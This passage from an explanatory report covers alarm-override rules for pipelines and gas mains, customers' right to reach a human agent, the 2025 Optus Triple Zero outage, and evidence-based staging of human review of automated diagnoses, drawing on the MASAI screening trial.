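Members of the public objected that the decree allowed Enbridge to spill oil for ten minutes. EPA replied that the decree authorized no spill, and that staff needed time to investigate because every leak-detection system gives false alarms. That is a fair defense of having a deadline, but ten minutes is still long enough for a line to lose 76,000 gallons.

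The rule for restarting after column separation is less convincing. Staff calculate how long the gap will take to fill, and a manager approves the estimate. Longer estimates need approval from more senior managers. But in 2010 a supervisor approved the second restart and a regional manager agreed to a third, and neither had better evidence than the operator. A safer rule would require an inspection of the pipe before any restart that follows an unexplained loss of pressure.

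A default also does nothing about a leak that raises no alarm. The decree required a new alarm for any loss of 3% or more of the oil over 24 hours. On Line 6B in 2010, 3% was about 357,000 gallons a day. Enbridge also had to look for a better threshold, and other alarms could detect a large leak sooner. But a company that has to stop for every unexplained alarm has a reason to prefer less sensitive alarms. The decree let Enbridge relax the improved threshold only if false alarms exceeded the expected rate, and never beyond 3%.

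### Where stopping is not safe

Stopping is usually a good choice for an oil pipeline because the oil can be delivered later, but it carries some risk. Line 6B broke about a minute after the operator raised the pressure at a downstream valve as part of the shutdown, although the underlying cause was years of corrosion and cracking. Repeated stops and starts also stress a pipe, which can make existing cracks grow.

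Disconnecting equipment on a power grid can spread a failure. On August 14, 2003, a protective relay in Ohio measured high current and low voltage on Sammis-Star, an overloaded transmission line. The relay was set to treat that combination as a short circuit, so it disconnected the line even though there was none. The power shifted to other lines, relays disconnected many of those too, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity. The US-Canadian task force that investigated found that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron beforehand could have prevented the wider blackout.

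Relays should still disconnect a line that has a real short circuit. But when it's unclear whether a line is overloaded or a sensor is wrong, disconnecting the line is a poor default. A planned reduction in demand may be better, though it leaves some customers without power because of what may be a faulty reading. Engineers need to simulate the choices beforehand, because an operator can't work out the effects on the rest of the grid in ten minutes.

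A gas main falls somewhere in between. Closing a valve stops the leak but puts out pilot flames, so a better first step may be to lower the pressure while a technician checks the street.

### When an operator was right to overrule the alarm

On September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet center for detecting nuclear attacks. The satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

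Petrov and the Enbridge analysts both dismissed an alarm from a system they had reason to distrust. Petrov knew the warning system was new, and he also doubted this particular alarm because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. Ground radar then showed nothing, which was evidence of a false alarm because the radar would have detected real missiles within minutes. The lack of phone calls to Enbridge was little evidence against a leak, because residents who smelled oil had no particular reason to call Edmonton.

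Petrov's evidence was inconclusive, and he later put the odds of a real attack at about even. A stronger justification for his decision is that confirming the attack could have led to a nuclear launch that nobody could undo. At Enbridge, the irreversible mistake was to keep pumping. An operator therefore needs much better evidence to overrule an alarm that calls for stopping than one that calls for something irreversible.

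### A procedure for the gas main

Suppose the software reports a leak on the gas main, but the operator believes cold weather caused the readings. The utility could settle the disagreement with the following rules, which borrow from the decree but use a milder default.

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who may act on the alarm? | The operator, the analyst or the shift supervisor can order the protective step alone, and none of them can veto it. |
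| Who may override it? | The operator, with the agreement of a second qualified person who has examined the readings separately. |
| What evidence do they need? | A cause that explains every abnormal reading, and a check that doesn't depend on the software's data and covers the right stretch of pipe. Earlier false alarms and a lack of phone calls don't count. |
| Whom must the operator call? | A technician, who leaves at once, and the 911 center, to ask about smells of gas. The operator informs the supervisor but doesn't need permission. |
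| How long do they have? | Ten minutes from the first alarm. The clock keeps running if the alarm clears or someone else takes over. |
| What happens if time runs out? | The control system lowers the pressure to the minimum that keeps pilot flames lit. If a second sensor or someone on the street confirms a leak, the operator closes the valve, without waiting for the deadline. |
| Who may restore the pressure? | Someone who did not make the original diagnosis, after the technician has checked the ground with a gas detector. |
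| What happens at a shift change? | The outgoing operator stays until the ten minutes are up. If the cause is still unknown, the incoming operator gets a written record and studies the readings before seeing the previous shift's conclusion. |

The utility should adjust the ten-minute limit to its own network. A main beside a school may need a shorter limit, while one in open country could allow time for the technician to arrive. Nobody on shift should be able to extend the limit, because Enbridge's staff used a draft procedure to extend theirs. Making the default automatic helps, provided engineers have tested how a sudden pressure change affects the rest of the network.

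The last rule uses the one advantage of a shift change, a new person looking at the problem. At Enbridge, the third operator noticed the pressure drop by going back to the original data. But the analyst who had first diagnosed column separation was back on duty that morning, so someone in the control room still had a reason to defend that diagnosis.

Staff also need to practice disagreeing. Enbridge trained its operators mostly as individuals, and its simulator had no alarms from the leak-detection software. The NTSB recommended that the company train operators, analysts and supervisors together twice a year. In one useful exercise, a respected colleague would play an analyst who confidently gives the wrong cause, to test whether the operator still lowers the pressure when the ten minutes are up.

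## When a customer should be able to speak to a person

Under the rules for the gas main, the operator asks the 911 center whether anyone has reported a smell of gas. Some of those people will have called the gas company first, and software may have answered. In the Enbridge accident, residents reported a smell to 911 and nobody told the control room. So when a utility automates its customer line, it is deciding both how people get help and how much of what they notice reaches an operator.

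### What people want a person for

The research and advisory company Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026. Of these, 87% said it was essential for companies using generative AI in customer service to also offer a way to reach a human agent. Half said service was easier when companies used generative AI. A customer can like quick automated answers and still want the option of speaking to a person.

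Gartner's announcement doesn't name the countries, explain how Gartner found the respondents or give the wording of the questions. The sample mixes business buyers with consumers, and there are no separate results for utilities. People can also call an option essential without being willing to wait 20 minutes for it. The survey is fair evidence that customers want the option, but it doesn't show that they get better service when they use it.

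Some of the demand for a person comes from people who think their case is unusual. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, offered students a free stress assessment. About 40% signed up when a doctor would make the diagnosis, compared with 26% when a computer would. In later experiments, people who saw themselves as more different from others resisted AI more, and the resistance disappeared when the AI only supported a human's decision. Their worry has some basis, because when Gil de Avalle and colleagues gave troubleshooting models a remark that the flowchart didn't cover, the models often chose a step that didn't fit.

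People also forgive software less easily than they forgive each other. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less likely to rely on it afterwards, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. The same researchers later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its answers, even slightly. Letting customers leave the automated system may have a similar effect. When Gartner asked customers who were unwilling to use AI what might change their minds, the most common answer was the ability to switch to a person.

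A person can also make an exception or a promise, such as holding off a disconnection or having a crew there by six. Exceptions depend more on authority than on being human, since a company could let software grant a week's delay and many agents have no power to grant one. Being human may matter more for promises. *How Good Is AI at Twisting Arms?* (2025), by James Choi, Dong Huang and colleagues, compared AI and human callers who asked people to repay overdue loans. The AI callers recovered substantially less. People who took over the calls after six days closed much of the gap, but a year later the borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment. The researchers suspect that a promise to a machine feels less binding. They studied promises that customers make, so it is still a guess that customers put more faith in a human agent's promise.

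Frightened callers want reassurance, and AI can word it. *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) found that messages written by AI made people feel more heard than messages written by humans, but that people felt less heard when they knew a message came from AI. A company should still tell callers when they are dealing with AI, because a caller who smells gas should know who or what is giving the instructions.

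Customers also want someone to be answerable. Jake Moffatt bought a full-price ticket after Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount later. He had to take the airline to a Canadian tribunal to get compensation. The airline argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had told him, but the tribunal disagreed and in 2024 ordered it to pay about C$812.

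The last reason is that automated systems get stuck. According to Gartner, customers who go through several failed AI conversations before reaching a person are less likely to use the tool again. A utility may also lose the customer's report if they hang up, which matters more to it than their annoyance.

### How customers fare with AI

People's stated preferences can be a poor guide to how well they do. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from a chatbot or a person. When customers didn't know they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as much as the company's proficient staff and four times as much as its inexperienced staff. When it said at the start that it was a chatbot, sales fell by about 80%. Nothing else about the chatbot had changed, so the drop came from what customers thought of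 it. However, sales are an odd measure of benefit to the customer.

A larger experiment found less resistance to AI. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent or a choice of the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers and were 17% more likely to still be in the job after a month. Among those given a choice, 78% picked the AI. Unlike a call about a fallen wire, a job interview follows a predictable course, and the applicant is prepared for it.

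AI can also help agents instead of replacing them. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 support agents at a software company as it introduced a tool that suggested replies during text chats. Agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The newest and least skilled agents improved most, in both speed and quality, while the best agents got slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. Customers were more polite and asked for a manager less often. At a gas company, such a tool might also make new agents sound more like experienced ones, while the most experienced might do slightly worse by following suggestions they didn't need.

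Octopus Energy, a British supplier, had staff check AI-drafted emails. In May 2023 its chief executive, Greg Jackson, reported that 80% of customers were satisfied with those replies, compared with 65% for replies that trained staff wrote themselves. The company did not assign the emails at random, so the AI may have received the easier ones. Still, the result suggests that customers are not always better served by a reply in a person's own words.

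In 2024 the payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents, with similar satisfaction scores and fewer repeat inquiries. A year later its chief executive said that cutting costs had lowered quality, and the company began hiring people so that customers could always reach one. In a separate Gartner survey published in July 2026, only 24% of customer-service leaders could show positive financial returns across their uses of AI.

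In these studies, customers did as well or better with AI in several routine exchanges, but worse where the outcome depended on a commitment. None of the studies measured calls in which someone was in danger or the company was wrong about what was broken. On this evidence, a utility could reasonably let software handle meter readings and bill questions, but it would need to run its own trial before letting software judge fault reports.

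### Where the law gives a right to a person

Spain has the broadest of these laws. Law 10/2025 covers all companies that supply water, gas or electricity in Spain, whatever their size (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025). They must let customers speak to a person on request. The law also covers telecoms companies, but their own sector's rules take precedence. It took effect on December 28, 2025. Companies have until December 28, 2026, to adapt their services (KPMG, 2026).

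Lawyers describe its standard for answering the phone differently. Clifford Chance's *Los servicios de atención al cliente en la normativa de protección* (2026) gives an average wait of under three minutes, while the law firm Monlex refers to 95% of calls being answered within three minutes. The difference matters in a storm, because a company can have a short average wait and still leave a few hundred people on hold for half an hour. Monlex also advises companies to let callers move from a bot to a person at any point, including the start.

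The European Union has a narrower rule. Directive 2023/2673 lets consumers request human intervention when a trader uses chatbots or automated advice, but only for financial services sold at a distance, according to the European Parliament. It has applied since June 19, 2026, the date given by the law firm Linklaters. Under Ireland's version, summarized by Mason Hayes & Curran (2026), people buying financial products online or by phone can ask for a person instead of an AI chatbot. Neither rule helps a household without gas. The EU's data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. These could include cutting off a household for debt, but would rarely include the handling of a fault report.

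In Britain, the duty comes from the conditions of energy suppliers' licenses. *Guidance on expectations for consumers to be able to contact their supplier* (2025), from the energy regulator Ofgem, describes what suppliers may need to do to meet those conditions but does not prescribe it. The consultancy BFY Group, in *Ofgem Tightens Expectations on Customer Contact Ease*, interprets the guidance as requiring a route from any chatbot to a person. Ofgem's advice to consumers, *Understanding AI in the energy sector*, is softer and says that companies "should" make it easy to speak to a person.

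A much more specific duty has applied in Britain since August 1, 2025. Ofgem's *Consumer Standards* (2025) activated a license condition that requires suppliers to help, at any hour, customers whose gas or electricity has gone off because of a meter fault. Ofgem estimates that more than 80,000 customers a year seek such help outside office hours. Basing the duty on the customer's problem seems better than creating a general right to speak to a person about every billing question.

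US federal law gives customers no general right to speak to a person. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, would make companies transfer callers to a human agent in the United States on request. The Federal Communications Commission asked in 2024 whether phone, cable and broadband companies should have to offer a live representative. Federal pipeline rules require gas companies to have procedures for receiving and classifying reports of emergencies, but don't give the caller a right to a human agent.

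The customers who reported Australia's emergency-call failure in September 2025 all reached call-center agents, who dismissed the fault, so a right to speak to a person would not have helped them.

### The Optus emergency-call failure

Optus is Australia's second-largest telecoms company. Its customers reach the police, fire and ambulance services by dialing 000, known as Triple Zero. Optus has to carry those calls to a center run by its competitor Telstra, which passes them on.

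In the summer and fall of 2025, Optus's contractor Nokia was upgrading 18 firewalls, which filter network traffic. The first 15 upgrades went well. For the next one, at an exchange in South Australia, an Optus engineer decided to isolate the equipment first as a precaution. This meant locking a gateway that carried voice calls, which is safe only if the calls have another route. The instructions to Nokia didn't clearly ask for one. Nokia then chose a 2022 procedure that didn't include rerouting by default, and the error wasn't caught in three peer reviews. This account comes from an independent review by Kerry Schott, a former infrastructure executive. The newsletter CommsDay reported it, and TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, relayed that report.

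Nokia locked the gateway shortly after midnight on September 18. Ordinary calls failed briefly and then connected through another gateway. Emergency calls were handled differently because each one needs a new registration, and the phone has to select where to try next. Optus had also set a timer that ended an unanswered emergency attempt after ten seconds, while other Australian networks allow 150 to 600 seconds. It had shortened the timer to help one model of phone retry faster after a failed emergency call.

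Some phones then searched for a 3G network, which Australia had already switched off. Phones that got through often took 40 to 60 seconds, during which the caller heard nothing. EFTM (2025), a technology site, pointed out that a panicking caller would hang up and redial, which restarts the wait.

An alert went off within minutes of the work starting, and Nokia's staff attributed it to the upgrade. After a second alert about half an hour later, Optus opened an incident and asked whether the firewall work was responsible, but nobody investigated further. Checks after the work showed a rising rate of failed calls, which the engineers missed. The explanation was plausible because planned work often sets off harmless alerts, but the work was also the most likely source of a real fault. Attributing an alert to the upgrade therefore didn't show whether it was harmless.

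Optus couldn't tell them apart by monitoring emergency calls either, because it added up its figures for the whole country. Telstra's emergency center didn't notice anything, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. The center answers about 32,000 calls a day, or nearly 19,000 in 14 hours, so the 455 that never arrived were about 2.4% of its expected traffic, well within the usual variation.

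Between 10:13 a.m. and 2:11 p.m., five customers contacted Optus to say that they couldn't reach Triple Zero. The agents followed a script that asked whether the caller was in immediate danger. They then looked for a technical problem in the caller's phone or the nearby network, according to the review quoted in Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure*. Nobody had told the agents of an outage. One caller ended up asking about a new handset. None of the five reports went any further, and Schott later told a parliamentary committee that the recordings were "just terrible to listen to", according to iTnews' *Optus to expand headcount by up to 700*.

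At 1:31 p.m. the South Australian ambulance service told Optus that something was wrong. Optus then made test calls and declared a major incident at 1:51. At 2:20 it told Nokia to unlock the gateway. Service came back within minutes, ending an outage of about 14 hours.

According to James, in *Early warnings not heeded in deadly triple-zero outage*, 455 of the 605 people who tried to call Triple Zero (about 75%) never got through. Of the 150 who did, 84 connected by another path through Optus and 66 through Telstra's or TPG's network. Optus initially texted Telstra that about ten calls were affected, and did not learn until around midnight that there were more than 600. Not knowing the scale slowed the welfare checks that telecoms companies must make on people whose emergency calls failed. A government briefing from the following week, in the Department of Infrastructure's *FOI 26-187*, still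 gave the total as 631.

Optus has linked two deaths to the outage. Coroners were still investigating the deaths in September 2026, when a Senate inquiry recommended that the government consider taking the emergency call center away from Telstra, according to The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends*. The inquiry also called for a review of the "fragmented" process for welfare checks, according to Information Age's *Triple Zero should be taken out of Telstra’s hands*. In July the regulator, ACMA (2026), sued Optus Mobile over 1,005 alleged breaches. Each carries a penalty of up to A$250,000, so the theoretical maximum is about A$251 million.

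### Whether the review blamed the wrong people

Schott's review listed at least ten mistakes by Optus and Nokia, which Schott said "can only be explained by a lack of care" and poor adherence to procedure. Optus' chairman promised consequences for individuals, from financial penalties to dismissal (Manekar and Lahiri, 2025, *Inquiry into deadly Optus emergency call outage found failures in firewall upgrade*).

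The engineering blog Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* objects that this is hindsight. The engineer who did the upgrade followed the approved procedure correctly, yet the review counts that as a mistake. The review calls it astounding that staff overlooked the alerts, but doesn't consider how the alerts looked to someone who sees many harmless ones. It also doesn't explain why Nokia chose the old procedure. Isolating the firewall and shortening the timer were both attempts to make the network safer.

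The blog goes a little too far when it says that none of the ten mistakes involved a failure to follow the process. Some engineers had skipped meetings where they should have assessed the work. The review also criticizes the company's divisions, its contract with Nokia and a crisis manual of more than 40 pages. But the blog is right on its main point that firing the people who misread an alert doesn't help the next shift, which will see the same alerts on the same screens.

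The call center is an even clearer case. Its agents followed the script, and a more caring agent with the same script would probably have given the same advice. They lacked a reason to doubt the handset explanation and someone in the control room to tell.

### What a caller's report is worth

A faulty phone is a sensible first guess for a single report. Phones sometimes fail to reach emergency services, and Optus had shortened its timer because one phone had failed this way. The guess becomes much weaker with each further report. If faulty phones normally produce one such complaint a day, the chance of two or more in a given four-hour period is about 1.2%, and the chance of five or more is about one in a million. No agent could have made that calculation, because each may have heard only one of the five calls.

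Even the first report was worth checking, because a test call takes so little effort. It took 49 minutes for the ambulance service's message to lead to an order to unlock the gateway. If the first customer's report at 10:13 had led to an order as quickly, the order would have come at about 11:02, more than three hours earlier. At the average rate for the outage, over 100 fewer emergency calls would have failed, and probably more, since people make more calls during the day than at night.

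Callers can report faults that the network's sensors miss, and their errors are mostly independent of the sensors' errors. The national dashboard didn't show the problem to anyone who relied on it, but a customer could still notice that the line was silent. Similarly, a resident may smell gas from a leak that no pressure sensor has registered.

Calls from customers are also an unreliable way to detect faults. Callers mistake the smell of drains for gas, and they don't call from empty streets or in the middle of the night. The people worst affected may also be unable to call, like an Optus customer whose only phone was failing.

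### Which contacts go straight to a person

If every contact went to a person during a storm, many customers would wait hours for an answer. If 5,000 customers call within an hour and 20 agents spend four minutes on each, the last caller waits nearly 17 hours. Software can tell most of them when the power should be back, which is all they want to know, and leave the agents free for the others. The table suggests how a company that supplies gas, power or phone service could divide contacts between software and agents.

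| Contact | Who takes it | What happens first |
|---|---|---|
| A smell of gas, a fallen wire, or emergency calls that don't connect | A person, ahead of everyone else in the queue | A technician leaves or an engineer makes a test call, and the control room hears at once. |
| Someone at the address depends on powered medical equipment | A person, whom the system alerts from a register of such customers | The agent asks how long the battery will last and arranges backup if the repair will take longer. |
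| The same fault has come back after a repair | A person who can see the earlier reports | The agent reopens the diagnosis instead of repeating its steps. |
| The customer asks for a person, or the software has failed twice | A person, or a callback at a stated time | The customer doesn't have to explain again. |
| A bill, a meter reading or a known outage | Software | It answers, and asks about danger and medical needs if the supply is off. |

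If a caller smells gas and no agent is free, the software shouldn't leave the caller on hold. It can take the address, tell the caller to leave the building, and send a technician, then connect the call when an agent is available.

Repeated faults belong on the list because a failed repair is evidence against the diagnosis. Suppose the software's diagnoses are right 90% of the time. A repair lasts in 95% of cases if the diagnosis was right, and in 10% if it was wrong. When the fault comes back, the chance that the diagnosis was wrong is

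(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.67

When a customer calls again because a repair didn't work, the original diagnosis is more likely wrong than right, even if it was reasonable to trust it the first time. Software that treats each call as new will keep recommending the same repair.

### What the agent receives and may decide

The agent should get the customer's own words, the address, the time the trouble began and a list of recent work nearby. On September 18, an agent who could see that engineers had worked on a South Australian gateway that night would have had good reason to doubt that a faulty handset was keeping a South Australian caller from reaching Triple Zero. The software's diagnosis, such as "probable handset fault", can come last, after the customer has spoken, for the same reason that an operator should see the pressure chart before the diagnosis.

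Agents also need the power to act on what they hear. When a call concerns the gas main, the agent should be able to send a technician or open an incident in the control room without asking a supervisor. The agent shouldn't be able to close a report of danger as a fault in the customer's own equipment until someone has tested the network. For less urgent matters, the agent could postpone a disconnection, offer a credit up to a fixed limit and promise a callback. The promise should name the person who has to keep it, because a callback that nobody is responsible for does little to help the customer.

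After the outage, Optus set up its automated phone system to recognize reports of Triple Zero trouble and escalate them without relying on an agent's judgment. It is also moving about 300 call-center jobs back to Australia, mainly those that deal with Triple Zero, hardship and vulnerable customers, according to TelSoc. The first change is more promising because a program that detects the words "Triple Zero" can escalate a report even if an agent would find it implausible. A local agent with the old script could have told a caller to buy a new phone as easily as an overseas one. The program will miss callers who describe the problem in other words, so agents also need a duty to escalate these reports.

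### How a cluster of reports raises an alarm

A single report of danger should reach an operator immediately. Milder complaints, such as a boiler that keeps going out, mean little alone but may reveal a fault when several come from one place. Suppose a gas company divides its network into 50 districts, and each normally gets one such complaint every five hours. If the complaints are independent, a rule that raises an alarm when one district gets three in an hour will give about 1.4 false alarms a day across the network. Raising the threshold to four cuts that to about one every two weeks, but the company will take longer to learn of a real fault.

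Complaints are not independent, because boilers fail together on the first cold morning of winter and one post on a neighborhood website can prompt ten calls. The company should compare each hour's complaints with those from similar hours in its records, and set the threshold by testing it on past faults. It should also keep the districts small, because national totals on Optus's dashboard hid a failure in a few states.

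The alarm has to count what customers report and ignore what the agent or the software concluded. If the system had filed the five Optus calls under "handset fault", a search for network faults would have found none of them. AI has an advantage over a supervisor here because it can read every transcript as it comes in and group complaints that agents have labeled differently.

The alarm should appear on the operator's screen next to the sensor readings, with the addresses on a map and the customers' words one click away. Like the leak alarm in the previous procedure, it needs a deadline for responding and a person responsible for doing so. The company can test the whole route by having an employee call in a made-up report, unannounced, and timing how long the report takes to reach the operator. The operator should know that tests happen but not which calls are tests. During a test, a supervisor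 should be ready to stop any crew before it leaves.

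## Changing the amount of review once the system is in use

After a year of approving almost every diagnosis on the gas main, operators will ask why they still have to check them all. The company can't answer that with results from the silent trial, because the trial ended before the software influenced anything. The company needs evidence from live cases, and a way to restore the checks if it removes too many.

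### Three stages

At the first stage, a person checks every diagnosis before anyone acts on it. At the second, people check only the cases the software refers to them. At the third, the software acts on every diagnosis and people check a random sample afterwards.

| Stage | What the company must show before reducing review | What should make it increase review |
|---|---|---|
| Every case checked before action | The cases the software would not refer have an error rate below the break-even point, and reviewers catch most seeded faults. | The software does worse than operators working alone. It goes back to silent running. |
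| Only referred cases checked | Reviewers no longer prevent more harm than they cause on the referred cases, and people can correct a wrong action before it does serious damage. | A serious error in a case the software did not refer, too many errors in a random sample, or a change to the equipment or the model. |
| Random sample checked afterwards | There is no later stage. Sampling continues for as long as the system runs. | The same events, or a sign that the incoming data has changed. |

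The company should set the stage separately for each kind of diagnosis and each action, as it does with authority.

Restoring review should be easier than reducing it. A shift supervisor should be able to return to the previous stage of review on suspicion alone, but a reduction should wait until the system has handled a number of cases that the company set in advance. A company that checks the figures every week and reduces review as soon as they seem good enough will sometimes act on a lucky run.

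### A randomized test in breast screening

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested reduced human review on more than 100,000 women in Sweden. In European screening programs, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned examinations to that arrangement or to one in which AI first scored the cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were told to turn the marks on only at the end of their own reading.

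*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported 44% fewer readings and 29% more cancers found per woman screened. The final results, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026), cover interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that were found before the next round or within two years.

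| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the AI arrangement if the upper end of that interval was less than 20% higher, so it passed narrowly. Establishing even this required about 106,000 women and two years of follow-up.

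This is strong evidence that a program can reduce human reading without missing more cancers. But the AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, which may have made up for the missing second reader, so the result doesn't show that reducing human reading was harmless by itself.

The trial also kept at least one radiologist reading every examination, whereas many control rooms would be going from one reviewer to none. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to testing that change. According to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI alone found 98% as many cancers as standard reading did, with an interval from 93% to 104%. But radiologists read the same images, so no patient depended on the AI alone.

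There are other reasons for caution on a gas main. All the Swedish mammograms came from one manufacturer's machines and went through one version of the AI, while a gas network mixes old and new pipes and sensors. The researchers could use a cancer registry to find cancers that screening had missed, but there is no similar register of undetected gas leaks. People reviewing a possible leak also have less time than radiologists, because a house can fill with gas while they decide.

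The trial also can't show how an operator's skills would change if the software were always on. The radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read with AI or without it, so they kept practicing unaided, and most were very experienced.

A utility can still copy the method by randomly assigning half of its low-risk diagnoses to full review and half to reduced review, then comparing how many errors caused harm in each group. It should also copy the fallback, under which the 342 examinations that the AI failed to process went through standard reading.

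### How many clean cases it takes

Suppose the software is wrong in a share *p* of cases, and its errors are independent. The chance of *n* correct diagnoses in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

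*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 300 clean cases, the company can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean cases.

How low the rate has to be depends on the stakes. The table uses the break-even points from the value-of-review formula for the reviewer who catches 60% of errors. It assumes 900 cases a year that the software would not refer.

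| Loss from a wrong diagnosis | Break-even error rate | Clean cases needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 1.65% | About 180 | 10 weeks |
| $20,000 | 0.17% | About 1,800 | 2 years |
| $1 million | 0.003% | About 90,000 | 100 years |

Good software can easily fail this test. Software with a true error rate of 1 in 20,000, half the rate the company wants to rule out, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without an error. The company can allow for an error by planning a larger sample. The bound is about 4.7/*n* with one error and 6.3/*n* with two, so a test that permits one error needs about 47,000 cases instead of 30,000.

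A case counts as clean only if a crew or other good evidence has confirmed the cause. If "clean" means only that the reviewer raised no objection, and the reviewer catches 60% of errors, the bound becomes 3/(0.6 × *n*) and the company needs 50,000 cases.

Errors also come in clusters. One cold night can cause ten pressure drops, and software that misreads one may misread them all. A rough correction is

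effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *m* is the number of cases in each cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. With ten cases per cluster and a correlation of 0.3, 30,000 cases are worth only about 8,100, which supports an error rate below 1 in 2,700.

### Rare, severe faults

Suppose the company has 1,000 pressure drops a year and one ruptured main every ten years. It would take 300,000 years to observe 30,000 ruptures. A hundred similar companies that pooled their records would still need 3,000 years. If the software has correctly diagnosed all three ruptures in its history, the upper bound on its error rate for ruptures is 63%. (The 3/*n* shortcut doesn't work for such a small number.)

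Software that misdiagnosed every rupture and nothing else would still have an overall error rate of just 1 in 10,000.

The reviewer has no better record on ruptures than the software, so the lack of data is not by itself an argument for human review. The company has to decide on other grounds, such as whether the operator has separate evidence and enough time to use it. But it can't cite thousands of correctly diagnosed cold mornings as a reason to stop reviewing ruptures.

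### When the count starts again

The 3/*n* bound applies to one version of the software on one network. If either changes, the old cases no longer come from the system the company is running.

An update can improve an AI's average performance and still make it worse on some cases. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran 117,709 Norwegian mammograms through the version of the AI used in MASAI and through a newer one. Of 737 cancers that screening had found, the newer version moved 58 into the top score and 11 out of it. Under the Swedish rules, those 58 would have gained a second reader and the 11 would have lost one.

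The old version gave the top score to 90 of the 200 interval cancers, and the new version gave it to 89. Although the total barely changed, 23 cancers had moved into the top score and 24 had moved out of it. The new version became available in December 2024, more than a year before the final MASAI results appeared, so a clinic that installs the current product is not using the version that the trial tested.

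A company can shorten the new count by replaying its old cases through the new version, as Larsen and colleagues did. This works only if the company has kept the original inputs and the developer hasn't trained the new version on those cases. The company also needs to know when the model has been updated, so contracts should forbid the vendor to change it without notice. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise utilities to keep the power to disable AI features built into products they buy.

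Retraining the model restarts the count for the whole network, but a change to equipment may restart it for only part of the network. For example, installing a new plastic main restarts the count only in that district.

### What simulation can fill in

A simulator can quickly produce 30,000 ruptures with different pipe sizes, weather and failed sensors. A single misdiagnosis is useful because engineers can investigate it. Simulations can also test whether the software refers unusual cases to a person and whether the fallback works.

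A clean result is less informative. Suppose a share *g* of real ruptures involves something that the simulator leaves out, such as a sensing line still connected to a retired pipe. Even if the simulator is perfect for the rest, the upper bound on the real error rate is roughly

(1 − *g*) × 3/*n* + *g*

If *g* is 1%, the bound stays at about 1% no matter how many simulations the company runs. Nobody can measure *g* in advance, because it comes from what the engineers didn't think to include.

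Recorded data has a similar weakness. HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* reports that a screening AI did well on past mammograms, but when researchers tried it on current cases from 12 London sites, it recalled more women than planned and they had to adjust the study criteria.

### What to record

| Measure | How to get it | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
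| Catch rate | The share of seeded faults that reviewers correct | A fall suggests inattention, tiredness or harder test cases. |
| Wrongful overrides | The share of right diagnoses that reviewers reject, according to the crews' findings | A rise suggests too much suspicion or poor evidence on the screen. |
| Time per review | The typical time, and the share of reviews under 30 seconds | A sharp fall suggests that people are approving without looking. |
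| Agreement rate | The share of diagnoses that reviewers approve | It has several possible causes and needs the other measures. |
| Drift in the data | The share of cases in each confidence band, and readings outside their past range | The network, the sensors or the weather may no longer resemble the training data. |

The company can check for drift without knowing which diagnoses are right. If the software normally refers 10% of 250 cases a quarter, chance alone will almost always keep the number between 11 and 39, so a quarter with 50 referrals needs an explanation. The shift in the Norwegian mammograms was subtler. The developer had set up the older version to give each score to about a tenth of examinations, but in Norway it gave 12.2% a score of 1 and only 5.0% a score of 2.

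At the third stage, the random sample has to reveal a rise in errors. Suppose the company checks 100 cases a quarter, normally finds one error in every 200, and restores review if it finds three or more in a quarter. This rule would give a false alarm about once in 18 years. It would detect a jump to a 5% error rate in the first quarter 88% of the time, but a rise to 2% only about a third of the time. A company with 250 cases a quarter would need almost as large a sample as one with 10,000, so small companies save much less by sampling.

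### Agreement and seeded faults

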